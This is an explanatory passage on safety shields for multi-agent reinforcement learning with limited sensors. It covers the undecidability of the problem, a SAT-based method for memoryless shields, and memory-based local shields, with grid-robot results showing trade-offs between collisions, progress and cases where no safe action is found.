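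For a single agent, the search for a classical shield always ends, even if the agent's sensors are limited and the shield has to track sets of possible states. Tracking these sets is not enough when two agents see different things and can't communicate. What agent A can safely do depends on what agent B will do, which depends on what B has seen and what B infers A has seen, and so on.

Each new observation can add to this chain of guesses about guesses. The shields may therefore have to store more and more information about the past, and no general formula gives an upper limit on how much. With such a formula, an algorithm could try every pair of shields up to that size.

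In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can solve every case of a closely related problem, designing distributed controllers. Proofs of this kind turn any computer program into rules that two agents can obey only if the program behaves in a certain way, such as never stopping. An algorithm that could always tell whether the agents can obey their rules could also tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

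Some cases can still be solved, but undecidability means that any method that always finishes must either fail on some problems that have a solution or handle only a restricted class of problems.

#### Searching for compatible choices

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) presents a method that always finishes. It searches only shields that have no memory and decide from the agent's current observation, and there are finitely many of these. The method can therefore report failure where a shield with memory would have worked.

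The method starts from a joint shield and has to choose a split for every state. These choices depend on each other. In a small example from the paper, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the two states apart. If the split fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 would have to respond differently in the two states, which it can't do. If the split fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it in the first state and choose the opposite action in the second.

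If each state has only two possible splits, 30 states give more than a billion combinations. Melcer and colleagues therefore use a satisfiability solver, the same type of program that Carr and colleagues used for single agents with limited sensors. In their experiments, the shields prevented safety violations in environments that earlier methods could not handle, often without making the agents worse at their tasks.

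#### Local shields with a memory

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) presents local shields that do have a memory. The setting extends the POMDP to several agents, each with its own observations and no way to communicate. Designers describe the safe behaviour of the whole group in a small formal language, and a program translates it into one shield per agent. Each shield tracks which situations the group could be in, given what its own agent has seen.

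In the simplest example, two robots are blind. Every observation is the same, so a shield without a memory cannot distinguish one step from the next. The designers specify three safe positions for the group to pass through in order. Each shield then only needs to count the steps, and both robots reach their targets without a collision.

The main tests used random grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and two or three robots that chose at random among the allowed actions. Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield, which often makes the robots stay where they are, with the most permissive one their method can produce. These are the results on 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles, which leave only seven free cells:

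| Robots | How far each robot sees | Cautious shield: all targets reached | Permissive shield: all targets reached | Permissive shield: no safe action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | nothing | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed any collisions. Without a shield, robots collided in 73% of runs with two robots and 97% of runs with three. But the permissive shield often reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. Yang and Yoshida count these failures separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something at that moment. The cautious shield never failed this way, but the robots using it rarely made progress.

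Improving the robots' vision helped most. When three robots could see two cells instead of one, the failure rate fell from 41.4% to 2.2%, and they reached their targets about twice as often.
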